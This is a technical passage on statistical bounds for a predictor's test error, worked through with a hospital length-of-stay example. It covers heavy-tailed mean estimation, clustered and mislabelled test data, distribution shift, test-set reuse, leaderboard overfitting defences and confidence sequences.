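Someone who needs a bound on the unclipped mean but cannot name a maximum error can instead assume a limit on the standard deviation σ. This assumption rules out the construction behind the theorem. An error that occurs with probability p and lies a distance d above the mean contributes at least pd² to the variance. So d is at most σ/√p, and the error can raise the mean by at most about σ√p. If σ is at most 6 days, an error that affects one patient in 100,000 can add only about 0.02 days to the mean.

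Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, review the main methods for this setting. Each gives an estimate of the mean and a margin to add to it. The table shows the margins in days for 400 patients, assuming σ is at most 6 days, twice the observed value.

| Method | Margin | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | σ/√(nδ) | 1.34 | 9.49 |
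| Median-of-means | σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| Catoni | σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 2 ln(1/δ))) | 0.74 | 1.13 |

Chebyshev's inequality applies to the ordinary test error, but its margin grows rapidly as δ falls. Lugosi and Mendelson note that this margin can't be improved much for the ordinary average, because one huge error can change the average substantially.

Median-of-means divides the test cases into k blocks, averages each block and takes the median of these averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is within two of its own standard deviations of R with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half of the block averages are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). This bound requires 24 blocks for 95% confidence. The constant 32 in the table's formula is pessimistic, and with it median-of-means has a smaller margin than Chebyshev's only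 above about 99.4% confidence. The exact binomial tail shows that 11 blocks of 36 patients are enough for 95% confidence, which reduces the margin to 2.0 days.

Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large errors. The ordinary average is the number y for which the differences L_i − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimate is the y that solves

Σ ψ(α(L_i − y)) = 0, where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

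The scale α depends on n, δ and the assumed σ. For the hospital at 95% confidence, it is about 0.02 per day. An error 20 days above y then counts as 19.6 days above y, and one a million days above y counts as about 945.

Catoni's margin cannot be improved much. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can guarantee a two-sided margin below σ√(ln(1/δ)/n), which is 0.52 days here. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (van Parys and Zwart, 2026) constructs an estimator that is off by more than Δ in a given direction with probability at most (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2). For a fixed Δ, no estimator's worst-case failure probability can fall at a faster exponential rate as n grows. Setting the probability bound equal to δ and solving for Δ gives a margin of σ√(δ^(−2/n) − 1). With 400 patients this is 0.74 days, the same as Catoni's, but with 10 it is 0.91σ, while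 Catoni's is 1.22σ.

All these margins require a limit on σ that the test set cannot provide. Chen's notes list the variance, too, as uncontrollable. The model with the mistyped values has a standard deviation of about 3,160 days, and at that σ Catoni's margin would be 390 days. Yet 99.6% of test sets would contain no evidence against the assumed limit of 6 days. The hospital can cap predictions in code, but it cannot enforce a limit on σ that way. So it should cap the predictions first and assume a limit on the variance only for outcomes it cannot cap.

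Some estimators of the mean, such as median-of-means, can be computed without knowing σ, but their error still depends on it. Lee et al. (2025), in *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, study another such estimator, which has the best possible constant when the variance is finite. They prove that it also tolerates corrupted data and, up to constants, is optimal for some distributions with infinite variance. These are good reasons to use it as an estimate, but it can't give a numerical upper bound on the true mean without an assumption that limits σ.

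If the variance may be infinite, one can instead assume only a limit on the average of |L − R|^q for some q between 1 and 2. The margin then shrinks only as n^(−(q−1)/q), so with q = 1.5, halving it takes eight times as many cases rather than four times as many. Under stronger moment assumptions, *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs intervals that are valid at every sample size and whose coverage approaches the stated level in large samples, even for errors with no maximum.

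## Whether the test cases represent future cases

A cap on stays and predictions gives the hospital a valid B, but the guarantee also requires the test patients to be independent draws from the population of future patients. This can fail if the test cases depend on one another, if they come from a fixed pool instead of the population, if some of their labels are wrong, or if the population changes after the test. Dependence widens the margin, but a larger test set can make up for it. The other three can shift the test error itself, which testing more cases of the same kind does not correct.

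### Test cases that come in groups

Suppose the hospital belongs to a group with hundreds of wards of equal size, and the group will use the model in all of them. The testers picked 40 wards at random and 10 stays at random from each. Patients in the same ward share staff, discharge rules and often a type of illness, so the model's errors on them tend to be similar, and the 400 errors are therefore not independent. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the 40 ward averages, with n = 40, because they are independent, lie between 0 and 30 days and have mean R. The margin is 30 × √(2.996/80) = 5.81 days instead of 1.84, and the bound rises from 4.24 to 8.21 days.

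Svante Janson proved a more general inequality in 2004, which also covers dependence that does not fall into neat groups. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, explain it with a graph. Draw a point for each test case and a line between any two cases that may depend on each other, then colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. If this takes χ colours, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

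R ≤ test error + B·√(χ·ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Cases of the same colour are independent, and the proof in effect treats each colour as a separate test set of n/χ cases. In the ward example, the 10 patients in a ward all need different colours, so χ = 10 and the margin is again 5.81 days. If each patient's error depended only on the errors of the patients admitted just before and after, two colours would be enough and the margin would be 2.60 days.

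A margin of 5.81 days allows for the worst case, in which all 10 patients in a ward have the same error. Real groups are usually less uniform. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the errors' variance that lies between groups. With groups of m cases, the variance of the test error is about 1 + ρ(m − 1) times what it would be for independent cases. Kish described this factor, the design effect, for surveys in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for the wards is 1.9, and the normal approximation's margin grows from 0.25 to 0.34 days. Gaffke's bound on the 40 ward averages is then about 4.4 days, compared with 2.75 for 400 independent patients. Most of the increase comes from the imaginary 30-day error, which is one of 41 values instead of one of 401.

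In tests of language models, groups arise when several questions concern the same passage or when a question appears in several languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. The calculation adds up each group's deviations from the overall mean score, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Deviations in the same direction add up before they are squared, so similar scores within a group raise the standard error. Miller compared clustered with ordinary standard errors on three tests. The last column of the table shows roughly how many independent questions would have given the same precision.

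| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

Several attempts at the same question also form a group, so answering 100 questions four times each gives 100 independent averages, not 400 independent scores.

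Clustered standard errors are less reliable in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions in groups, giving each group its own accuracy scattered around the model's overall accuracy. Clustered normal intervals and intervals that ignored the groups both fell short of their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the stated coverage at every test size, but it again had an advantage because its assumptions matched the simulation's.

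These results are compatible with Miller's advice, because Miller's tests have hundreds of groups and the simulated ones had at most 100 questions. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which tend to be too small when there are fewer groups. It puts the false rejection rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 groups. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for small clustered tests. However, if the groups are independent and equal in size, any bound for losses with a known range can be applied to the group averages, and its guarantee holds for any number of groups.

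When a test generates many questions from one template, its effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. A model's results on questions for the same rule are highly correlated, with ρ about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40. The test's thousands of questions are therefore equivalent to about 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, this widens the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate three leading models whose scores are within a point of each other.

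Even a tiny ρ can matter when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied differences between closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median ρ was 0.001, which gives a design effect of 1.88. Two of the nine model pairs had much larger design effects, 31.5 and 6.7, because the gap between the models was concentrated in a few subjects. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 groups.

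Whether similar errors within a group require a wider margin depends on how the cases were sampled, according to a result by Abadie and colleagues that *GYROval* cites. If the testers had drawn 400 stays at random from all the wards together, the errors would be independent draws from the population, however much the wards differed, and the margin would again be 1.84 days. Likewise, MMLU-Pro needs a correction for its 14 subjects if they stand in for a wider range of subjects, but not if the claim is only about those 14.

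### The pool and the population

Many testers use a fixed pool of cases, such as the questions in a published benchmark, so they have to say whether their bound is for the average over the pool or over a wider population. Suppose the hospital has an archive of N = 1,000 past stays and tests the model on k of them, chosen at random. By the finite-population formula in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), the difference between the test error and the archive average has standard deviation

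σ·√((N − k)/(k(N − 1))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the archive. If σ is 3.0 days, this is 0.12 days for k = 400 and zero for k = 1,000, because no untested stays remain. But the future patients are not in the archive. Even if the archive is an independent sample from their population, testing all 1,000 stays leaves a Hoeffding margin of 1.16 days.

*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for testing language models on part of a pool of cases. It splits δ between the uncertainty in inferring the pool average from the tested cases and the uncertainty in generalizing from the pool to the population. For the second inference, it uses a Hoeffding margin that depends only on the size of the pool. This inference is valid only if the pool consists of independent draws from the population.

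NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, defines benchmark accuracy as the average over the given questions and generalized accuracy as the average over the wider population of similar questions. When the questions are fixed, the only randomness is in the model's answers, which may vary between attempts. The usual standard error also includes the variation between questions, so it is too large for benchmark accuracy but appropriate for generalized accuracy. As NIST notes, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

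Generalized accuracy is defined over a population of questions, but most benchmarks are not random samples from one. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that random sampling supplied at least some of the items in 17.1% of them and was the only method in just 7.0%. Benchmark developers also write questions themselves, filter existing collections by chosen rules, or use whatever data are at hand. Miller deals with this by treating the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population.

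If people wrote the test questions by a process that works like independent sampling, the interval covers the model's average error over all the questions they could have written that way. This helps to judge whether two models would change order if the same people wrote a new set. The interval offers no guarantee for the questions that users will ask, because nobody sampled those. The guarantee for the writers' own questions also fails if developers have already used the benchmark to choose or tune their models.

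Construction rules can also exclude part of a population that does exist. If they exclude a share W of future cases, then

R = (1 − W) × (true error on the kept part) + W × (true error on the excluded part),

and the test provides a bound only for the kept part. Suppose the archive omits patients with missing laboratory results, who will make up 20% of future patients. With a bound of 2.75 days for the others, the hospital can guarantee only that R is at most 0.8 × 2.75 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.2 days.

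In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) found that seven of ten widely used benchmarks exclude between 20% and 99.97% of their units of evaluation, such as research papers or user-product pairs. A fixed rule always removes these units, so reweighting the remaining units cannot make them represent the excluded ones.

Li also measured the effect on WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict relations between word meanings in the dictionary database WordNet. On average, the benchmark lacks about 63% of the possible answers to a question. After Li restored the missing answers, the order of one of 15 pairs of models reversed. DistMult had led ConvE by 0.0057 on a 0-to-1 measure of how highly each ranked the correct answer, and it now trailed by 0.0104. DistMult still led on another common ranking measure. This is mildly reassuring for rankings, but a change that affects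 two models equally would still affect a bound on one model's error, even though it cancels out when the models are compared.

### Wrong labels

So far the recorded outcomes have been correct. Suppose instead that the hospital's database contains some wrong discharge dates, so the recorded stay y sometimes differs from the correct stay y*. For each patient,

|y* − f(x)| ≤ |y − f(x)| + |y − y*|.

Across the population, the model's average error against the correct outcomes is at most its average error against the recorded outcomes plus the average recording mistake. If 2% of the records are wrong, each by at most 10 days, recording mistakes add at most 0.2 days to the hospital's bound.

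When each prediction is either right or wrong, a wrong label can change the loss by 1. Let η be the share of wrong labels, R the error rate against the recorded labels and R* the error rate against the correct ones. The two rates can differ only through the wrongly labelled cases, so R* is between R − η and R + η. A second lower limit applies if η is larger than R. The model can be correct on a wrongly labelled case only by disagreeing with the recorded label, which happens in at most a share R of all cases. In at least a share η − R, it therefore reproduces the wrong label and makes an error that the test counts as a success. Together,

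|R − η| ≤ R* ≤ R + η.

The hospital must also estimate η. Suppose it checks the records of 100 randomly chosen test patients against their charts and finds two mistakes large enough to change whether the prediction counts as wrong. The exact 97.5% bound on η is 7.0%. The 97.5% bound on the recorded error rate, from 20 errors in 400 cases, is 7.6%. Adding the two bounds shows, with 95% confidence, that R* is at most 14.6%, about twice the original bound of 7.2%. Checking all 400 charts would remove the need to add a bound on η.

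Label mistakes matter most when a model's recorded error is low. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, the standard test for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories. They judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best model's reported error on the test set is 1.2%. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, that model's error against correct labels is between 9.3% and 11.7% (10.5% minus or plus 1.2%).

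A model can get such a high score only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. The training labels probably contain the same mistakes, and 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The benchmark's creators never published category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. The estimate of 10.5% depends on those definitions, and others might count fewer mistakes. After correcting the labels and the benchmark's other faults, Larson and Leach retrained 13 models. Their accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and the best model reached 96.5%.

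Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. It confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but the reviewers used language models' answers as supporting evidence, which may have tilted some revisions towards the answers models tend to give. The 689 uncertain questions are 28% of the test, so the error rate on the full set is still poorly known.

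A faulty grader has the same effect as a wrong label. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates a model's own mistakes from defective questions and from correct answers that the grader rejects, for example because the model wrote the formula in an equivalent form. In the inequality, η is then the share of cases whose recorded loss is wrong for any reason.

### A population that changes after the test

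Even a perfect random sample with perfect labels comes from the population as it was at the time of the test. If the hospital opens a stroke unit or changes its discharge rules, future patients come from a different population. The total variation distance, ε, is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in one population and its probability in the other. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

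Two populations at distance ε share a common part with weight 1 − ε. An old patient comes from this common part with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a remainder specific to the old population. A new patient comes from the same common part with the same probability and otherwise from a remainder specific to the new population. The common part contributes equally to both average errors, so

new true error − old true error = ε × (average error in the new remainder − average error in the old remainder) ≤ B·ε.

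With ε = 0.05, the change adds at most 1.5 days, which raises the hospital's Gaffke bound from 2.75 to 4.25 days. The increase would reach 1.5 days only if the model were exactly right for the 5% of patients who disappear and off by 30 days for the 5% who replace them. A theorem in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) has the same form but multiplies the largest possible loss by a different distance.

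Most changes are milder than this worst case, and a bound can exploit this by using the variance of the errors. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived such a bound for any model whose loss has a known range. They measure change with the Hellinger distance, h, which also runs from 0 to 1 but is based on the square roots of probabilities. If R and σ are the true error and standard deviation in the old population, then in every population within distance h, the true error is at most

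R + 2Cσ + h²(2 − h²)·(B − R − σ²/(B − R)), where C = h(1 − h²)√(2 − h²).

The formula holds for h up to a limit that depends on R, σ and B. If R were 2.4 days and σ were 3.0 days, the formula would give 2.96 days at a distance of h = 0.05. The total variation distance could then be as large as 0.071, and B·ε alone would add 2.1 days. Since the hospital does not know R and σ, it must use upper confidence limits instead. With Gaffke's bound for R and Maurer and Pontil's limit for σ, each at 97.5% confidence, the formula gives about 3.9 days.

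The Hellinger bound is weaker than the total variation bound when some of the new cases are of a kind the old population lacked. If stroke patients are new to the hospital and make up 5% of admissions, h is 0.16. With R = 2.4 and σ = 3.0, the Hellinger bound is then 5.07 days, while the total variation bound is 3.90 days.

### Reweighting the test cases

When only the mix of inputs changes, the hospital can correct the test error instead of assuming the worst. Suppose a quarter of the test patients are over 80, but half of future patients will be. Suppose also that patients of a given age are otherwise the same as before, with the same distribution of stays. Importance weighting multiplies each test loss by

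w(x) = (probability of x among future patients) / (probability of x among test patients).

Patients over 80 get a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2, and the others get 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. When we average w(x) times the loss, the probability among test patients cancels, which leaves the average loss among future patients. If the model's mean error is 3.9 days for patients over 80 and 1.9 days for the others, the ordinary test error is 2.4 days and the weighted error is 2.9 days.

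The weighted losses are still independent, so the earlier bounds for independent losses apply, but the range is now B times the largest weight. Here the range is 60 days, which doubles the Hoeffding margin to 3.67 days. A type of patient that makes up 0.1% of the test population and 10% of the future one would have a weight of 100, which would raise the range to 3,000 days. If the test population lacks a type that the future one includes, no finite weight exists for that type.

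The weights must also be correct. If the hospital estimates them, the mean weighted loss can be off by up to B times the average absolute error in the weights, so an average error of 0.05 could shift the result by 1.5 days. In *CELEUS*, the weights instead correct for the testers' own choice of cases. The testers set the selection probabilities and keep them above a minimum, so the weights are known and bounded. The same kind of weighting can adapt conformal prediction intervals, which cover individual outcomes, to a changed mix of inputs.

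Weighting the test cases by their inputs cannot correct for a change in outcomes among patients with the same inputs. If a new policy sends everyone home two days earlier, the patients' ages and diagnoses stay the same, but the model's errors change.

### How large real shifts can be

The RVL-CDIP dataset contains scans released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies, most of them from the 1950s to 2006. Larson and Leach took models trained on these scans and tested them on a different population, documents from other sources. Image-only models lost 14 to 28 percentage points of accuracy, while text models lost 3 to 4. The original test set has 40,000 pages, so even Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of only 0.6 points. The smallest image-only loss was more than 20 times that margin.

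A tester could not have predicted this difference from the original scores, because those of image-only and text-only models overlap, at about 89% to 94%. Accuracy may depend on the source partly because 92% of the pages are stamped with litigation codes, which do not appear on documents from elsewhere. A classifier given only features of these codes reached 69% accuracy across the 16 categories, and a leading model lost 11 points when Larson and Leach removed them.

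Replacing the software that reads text from the scans also changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points with the same model design. That software is part of the predictor, so replacing it requires a new test even if the documents stay the same.

In an experiment on electricity forecasting, *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) varied the size of the shift. The typical forecasting error rose by 0.05 kilowatts under small shifts and by 2.7 kilowatts under extreme ones. A bound based on the Hellinger distance became infinite beyond a certain shift size, so it gave no guarantee for moderate to large shifts.

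### What to do when the shift is unknown

Bounds for a changed population need a value for ε or h, which the old test set cannot supply. Its cases all come from the old population, so they are equally compatible with a future population that is identical and one that is completely different. A guarantee for "any shift up to 5%" therefore replaces one unknown, the future error, with another, the size of the shift. The bound is still useful as a sensitivity analysis. If the hospital can tolerate an average error of 5 days, its Gaffke bound leaves room for an increase of 2.25 days, so using the model is safe for any ε up to 2.25/30, or 7.5%. The staff can then discuss whether a larger change is plausible.

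The hospital can compare the ages, diagnoses and laboratory values of new patients with those in the test set before it knows how long the new patients will stay. A large difference suggests that the old bound may no longer apply. A small difference is weaker evidence that it still does, because patients with the same inputs may now stay for longer or shorter times.

Only new outcomes can settle that question. With a fresh labelled sample, the hospital doesn't need to know ε or assume anything else about how the population has changed since the old test. Suppose it draws 100 recent patients at random and again finds an average error of 2.4 days with a standard deviation of 3.0. Gaffke's bound is then about 3.4 days, compared with 4.25 days from the old test of 400 patients with an assumed shift of 5%.

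The hospital gets length-of-stay labels without extra work when patients go home, but it gets the labels for short stays first. A sample of patients discharged in the first week after admission would leave out the long stays, on which the model may do worst. The hospital should select patients by admission date and wait until all of them have left or reached the 30-day cap. By then the sample is at least a month old, and its bound applies to the population at the time of those admissions. To rely on the bound for later patients, the hospital must assume that little has changed since.

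## Using the same test set more than once

Even if the hospital's 400 test patients perfectly represent its future patients, the guarantee covers only a predictor that nobody chose or adjusted using those patients' outcomes. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true error of 2.4 days, with a standard deviation of 3.0 days across patients, and make unrelated mistakes. Each model's test error varies around 2.4 days with a standard deviation of 0.15 days across test sets, and the lowest of the 100 is typically about 2.02 days. If the hospital picks that model and adds the normal approximation's margin of 0.25 days, it gets a bound of about 2.27 days. A bound computed this way would be below the true error in more than 99% of test sets.

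The proof in the opening section fixes f and then treats the test losses as independent draws with mean R. This is correct for each of the 100 models separately, but not for the model with the lowest test error, because the hospital can identify that model only by looking at the test losses, and it picks the one whose losses happened to be low.

### Choosing the best of several models

The repair is simple if the hospital fixes all k models before the test. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the hospital computes a bound for each model with a failure probability of δ/k instead of δ. The chance that any of the k bounds is false is then at most k × δ/k = δ. Since all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence, the hospital can choose any of the models for any reason, including a low test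 error. Hoeffding's margin becomes

B·√(ln(k/δ)/(2n)).

With k = 100 models, the margin rises from 1.84 to 2.92 days, and with 10,000 models it reaches only 3.71 days. The same correction works with any other bound. For a test error of 2.4 days, Gaffke's bound rises from 2.75 to about 3.1 days when the hospital picks from 100 models.

Some growth in estimation error with the number of models is unavoidable. Blum and Hardt (2015) prove in *The Ladder* that, in the worst case, no method can use n test examples to estimate the best score among k models with an error smaller than a constant times √(ln k/n), even if all the models are fixed in advance.

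The number k has to include every model anyone tried on the test set, not only those in the final report. Outsiders often don't know k. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites evidence that OpenAI, Meta and Google have tested multiple variants of their models on public "chatbot arenas", which rank models by users' votes. A reader who sees only the best variant's score can't correct for the others.

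The hospital can also avoid the correction by choosing a model using 200 of its patients and testing only that model on the other 200. The margin is then 2.60 days, however many candidates there were. With Hoeffding's inequality, this is smaller than the union bound's margin when there are more than 20 models, but a choice based on 200 patients is more likely to miss the best model than one based on all 400.

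### When earlier scores shape later models

Developers rarely fix all their models in advance. They test one, look at its score, change something and test again. Each new model then depends on the earlier scores, so the union bound must cover both the models the developers built and those they would have built if the scores had been different.

For right-or-wrong predictions, the score on n cases can take n + 1 values. As Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, a developer who follows a fixed strategy could therefore arrive at up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models in round k. Applying the union bound to all of them gives the last model a margin of

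√(((k − 1)·ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

which grows roughly as √k rather than √(ln k). With 400 patients, it is 27 percentage points for the tenth model, compared with 8 points for ten models fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack which shows that scores can really go wrong at this rate. Suppose the hospital runs a contest to predict whether each of the 400 patients will stay longer than a week. It hides the answers but publishes the accuracy of every entry. A contestant who knows nothing about medicine can do the following:

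1. Submit k lists of coin-flip predictions and note their scores.
2. Discard every list that was right for fewer than half of the patients.
3. For each patient, submit whatever most of the remaining lists predict.

The accuracy of a random list varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the lists that survive step 2 average about 52%. Each surviving list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong about any given test patient, and a majority vote of the roughly k/2 surviving lists amplifies this advantage. The contestant's predictions for future patients are still right only half the time, so the vote's accuracy on the test set overstates its true accuracy by about 0.23·√(k/n) until the effect begins to level off.

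| Random lists submitted | Accuracy on the test set | True accuracy | Hoeffding margin for that many fixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 50% | 8.1 points |
| 100 | 61% | 50% | 9.7 points |
| 400 | 71% | 50% | 10.6 points |
| 1,000 | 81% | 50% | 11.1 points |

After 100 lists, the overestimate is already larger than the margin that would be enough for fixed models. Rounding the published scores doesn't help much. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 400 patients.

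An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The final classifier was a vote among the 500 of these that looked best in training. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases. Checking each variable on the held-out data, which looks like good practice, amounts to 10,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have prevented the error, because the analyst would still have used the same data to select the variables and evaluate the result.

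### Revealing less about the test set

Developers can overfit to a test set only through what they learn about it, so one remedy is to tell them less. Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, gives the analyst the training set but keeps the held-out set behind an interface. For each model that the analyst submits, the algorithm

1. computes the model's average loss on the training set and on the held-out set;
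2. returns the training average if the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise;
3. otherwise returns the held-out average plus noise, and deducts one from a budget;
4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means changing any single held-out case barely changes the probability of any answer. A model built from such answers can't depend much on the particular cases in the held-out set, so its average loss there stays close to its true error. For m queries, an accuracy of τ and a budget of b, the required number of held-out cases grows as ln(m)/τ² times roughly √b. Testing m fixed models would already require the factor ln(m)/τ². The analyst can therefore make exponentially many queries in n, provided few of the submitted models overfit the training set.

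The constants, however, are large. For 100 queries, a budget of 10 and an accuracy of 10 points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 14 million held-out cases, compared with 415 for 100 fixed models. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points and far less noise than the proof requires. These settings prevented overfitting on the pure-noise data, and in a second simulation, where 20 of the variables carried some information, the analyst still found a good classifier. These results suggest that the method works much better than the theorem guarantees, but the hospital could not quote the guarantee.

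Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size η. If a new model's test error is lower than the best published error by more than η, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best error.

The proof counts the possible histories of published scores. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can improve at most about 1/η times. A history of k rounds is determined by which rounds had an improvement and the new score in each. There are therefore at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories, far fewer than (n + 1)^(k−1). Applying the union bound and Hoeffding's inequality to all the models in these histories gives a margin for chance variation, and the Ladder's rounding adds an error of at most η. A smaller η reduces the rounding error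 but allows more histories. The best choice of η gives an error proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

Here are the margins for 1,000 models and 50,000 test cases, at 95% confidence:

| How the models came about | Margin |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 1.0 point |
| Adaptive, with Ladder feedback | 9.5 points |
| Adaptive, with exact scores | 33 points |

The Ladder's guarantee applies only to the best score, not to every model's score. It also assumes that contestants don't pool feedback from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

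A second version of the Ladder needs no chosen step size, but there is no proof of its accuracy. It publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. When Blum and Hardt ran their attack against it with 4,000 hidden labels, its scores stayed within the error expected from picking the best of k random lists, while exact scores became badly inflated. They also applied it to 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition, and the ranking of the top ten hardly changed.

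A regulator or hospital can reveal still less by answering only "pass" or "fail" and stopping at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the developers could have listed in advance the model they would try after each failure. The list of models is therefore fixed, and the ordinary union bound applies. With at most 100 attempts, the hospital can use the margin of 2.92 days, even though the developers choose each model after the last one fails. Dwork and colleagues use a more general form of this argument for an algorithm called SparseValidate, which also gives yes-or-no answers.

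### Fresh test data

The safest remedy is to test the final model on cases that played no part in its development. This requires no union bound, however the model was developed. According to Dwork and colleagues, using a fresh held-out set for each round was the only safe general approach known before theirs.

Drawing fresh test sets from a fixed supply of data makes each set smaller and its margin wider. Dividing 400 patients into four sets of 100, for example, gives each of four successive models a Hoeffding margin of 3.67 days. Developers without a steady supply of new data like the hospital's discharges can keep two test sets. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows contestants their scores on a public set throughout the competition and uses a private set to determine the winners at the end.

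### Stopping when the results look good

Now suppose the hospital tests one fixed model on patients as they go home. It checks the bound after each new result and plans to stop once the bound is low enough. A 95% bound for a fixed n has a 5% chance of being too low at that n, but each additional look adds another chance of error. With ten equally spaced looks, a two-sided 95% normal interval misses the true value at least once in about 19% of tests, and if the looks continue forever, it is certain to miss at some point.

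A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, … for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, R ≤ Uₙ for every n at once. An ordinary bound holds with that probability only for each n separately, so each n has its own 5% chance of failure, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove that the bounds are valid at all n together if and only if they are valid whenever the tester stops, under any stopping rule. The tester may also continue after deciding to stop.

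The betting method gives a confidence sequence directly, because when the gambler bets against the true error, no stopping rule can raise the expected capital above 1, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound is Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single time to all times. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use it to build their sequences.

Howard and colleagues also give a formula that resembles Hoeffding's. For a one-sided bound on losses with range B, the margin is

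0.85·B·√((ln ln(2n) + 0.72·ln(5.2/δ))/n).

The term ln ln(2n) pays for the unlimited looks, and it grows extremely slowly. The table compares the margins in days:

| Patients | Hoeffding, one look at a fixed n | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.84 | 2.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 40,000 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when simplicity is essential. Another of their sequences stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary normal interval as the sample grows 100,000-fold. If the hospital knows it will look only four times, after 100, 200, 300 and 400 patients, it can instead use a union bound over the four looks, which gives a margin of 2.22 days after 400 patients.

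Early stopping can save a lot of labelling. *CELEUS*, the method for testing language models on part of a pool, stops when its interval reaches a target width. It needed 54% to 62% fewer cases to do this than competing methods, partly because it also selects informative cases and uses predicted scores for the rest.

A confidence sequence allows the hospital to stop testing whenever it likes, but not to change the model. If the developers adjust the model after seeing the first 200 results, the bound for the new version must be computed from patient 201 onward.

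### What happened to heavily reused test sets

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers for almost a decade on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the reported progress was real. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images, and made new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

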